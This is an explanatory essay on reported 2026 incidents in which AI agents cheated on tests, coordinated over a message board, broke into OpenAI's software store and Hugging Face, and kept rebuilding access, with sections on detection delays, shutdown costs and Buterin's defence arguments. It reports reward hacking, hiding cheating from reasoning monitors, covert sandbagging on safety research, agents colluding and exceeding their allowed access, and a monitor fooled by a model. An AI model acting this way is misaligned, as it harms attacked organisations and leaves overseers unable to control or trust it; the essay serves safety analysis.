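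An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid also found ways to limit the spread. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 cheated after an honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 after a second warning. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, most of the tendency to cheat on the next problem disappeared. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These were all programming tasks in which cheating harmed nobody, so agents might be less willing to copy a teammate if that meant cutting off a city's power.

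### What the incidents predict

Christiano says people are already in an "escalating conflict" with the AI systems they build. He attributes this to training and says penalties for cheating sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly. OpenAI's investigation supports the point about training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often, and OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded this. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention.

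If Christiano is right, the next generation of AI systems will cheat in less noticeable ways and will seek more control when a task is hard enough. The clearest sign would be agents that treat people as obstacles, for example by misleading the staff who could end their run. The Hugging Face agents did almost none of this.

Kaplan blames negligence and would expect such break-ins to stop once companies set solvable tasks and seal their test environments properly. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, which is good evidence that the tasks mattered. The models' setup also mattered, since their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI later gave them the instructions and software that its customers' versions use.

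But two facts count against Kaplan's version of events. OpenAI started the agents separately and meant to isolate them, so they weren't copies of one program dividing up a job. The agents also knew the rules and broke them, so they weren't just following a badly written instruction. Companies will also keep giving AI some tasks that turn out to be impossible. A utility might ask an agent to restore power by noon when the spare part is three days away. The utility would need the agent to report the problem rather than take equipment from a neighbouring grid.

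Erdil is more reassured than Kokotajlo by how well most current models behave. On this view, developers can continue to reduce bad behaviour as they learn what causes it. Anthropic's tests give this view some support. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. According to The Decoder, AISI also found that cheating depends on how a model is trained as well as how capable it is.

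A 30% rate is still very high for a system that might run a control room. Anthropic adds that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one. But other models might behave better only when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on safety research, a warning that a model can improve on one measure while developing a problem nobody was measuring.

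The incidents are strong evidence that AI agents will sometimes cooperate on a large scale to break rules in order to finish a task, but weak evidence that they want lasting control, since neither company's findings show an agent pursuing it. An agent with a long-running task could still seek control to help finish it, without valuing control for its own sake. The agents on the message board had only days, yet some passed their notes to successors. On 19 July, agents running a different model found tools the earlier ones had left and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store.

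### How long people took to notice

| Incident (2026) | Began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January | Anthropic, August | About 7 months |
| Anthropic's other three incidents | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | Up to about 3 months |
| Agents take over OpenAI's software store | 26 June | OpenAI: first alert 27 June, full takeover found 5 July | 1 to 9 days |
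| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 2 days and 9 days |
| Agents take over part of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | OpenAI, 19 July | Less than a day |

Detection took longest at companies that weren't looking for incidents. Anthropic found its first three cases within two days of starting to search, but the two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Hugging Face detected its incident sooner because it had AI models sorting through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI then helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days.

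OpenAI's main failure was that it didn't act on what it had noticed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI would have lost very little by stopping it then, and doing so might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later.

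OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. It says its current monitoring, in which AI reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's experience suggests some caution about relying on this kind of monitoring. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did reliably catch such behaviour.

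### Switching the systems off

OpenAI's first attempt to regain control worked for less than two days. The company replaced the compromised software store on 6 July, which wiped the agents' messages, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By early on 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet, and that afternoon they were exchanging messages again.

The second attempt was much more thorough. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and blocked their message boards. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Turning everything off took OpenAI more than a week, even though it owned the computers and faced no resistance.

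Luck may also have helped stop the attack on Hugging Face. In the early hours of 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process shut them down. The attack had already lost most of its force when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

These agents kept tools and stolen data on other companies' services, but they ran on OpenAI's computers. Cutting the power or the network connection there would have stopped them. A system that had copied itself to computers elsewhere would be much harder to stop, because people would first have to find the copies and then persuade their hosts, perhaps in several countries, to switch them off. None of the incidents tested whether people could do this. Anthropic says Claude did not try to copy itself elsewhere in the three cases the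 company reported in July.

A shutdown is also harder to order when people depend on the system. OpenAI could switch off a research model without disrupting customers because none used it. If a utility had handed its dispatching to AI and laid off its experienced operators, disconnecting the AI could cause a blackout.

An operator comparing costs would shut the system down when

p × D > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, D is the damage a takeover would do and C is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose the shutdown would cost $1 billion and a takeover would do $1 trillion of damage. Society should then want a shutdown if there is even a 0.1% chance that the alarm is real. But a utility that counted only $5 billion of its own losses would wait until the chance reached 20%, by which time the AI might have prepared for a shutdown. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring utilities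 to practise running the grid without AI, which would lower C.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks that accounts of takeover underestimate the defenders. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest AI should be able to put air filters and virus detectors in buildings.

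Buterin applies this to the biological attack that kills nearly everyone in *AI 2027*. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant testing threefold and better immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, which Buterin thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose, if they made an attack likely to partly fail.

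The argument about hacking matters more for infrastructure. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws, but if software developers had similar tools, they could fix the flaws before releasing their code. Buterin expects this to favour defenders in the long run. He also proposes that people run their own AI systems on their own devices to warn them when another AI is trying to manipulate them.

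The Hugging Face case supports both sides of this argument. AI helped the company detect the attack and keep up with the attackers. But safeguards on the leading commercial models blocked analysis of the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. This fits Buterin's view that defence requires capable AI to be widely available, although that helps attackers too.

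Buterin concedes that many of his defences would be unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline, and that defence fails if one AI gets very far ahead. How far ahead it gets depends on the speed of progress. The best downloadable models are at least four months behind the leaders at hacking. At Agent-4's pace in *AI 2027*, a four-month lag would amount to about 17 years of progress. If AI instead improves at about today's pace, good security can partly make up for the same lag.

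The defenders' AI also has to stay on their side. In *AI 2027*, the second-strongest system doesn't protect people, because the American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other. In the Hugging Face attack, agents running two different OpenAI models cooperated readily, though both models came from the same company and the agents had similar tasks. Buterin's defence would be safer with AI systems from several developers and with protections that don't depend on AI, such as manual controls at substations. Utilities could install more of these protections before 2029, and wouldn't need superintelligence to design them.
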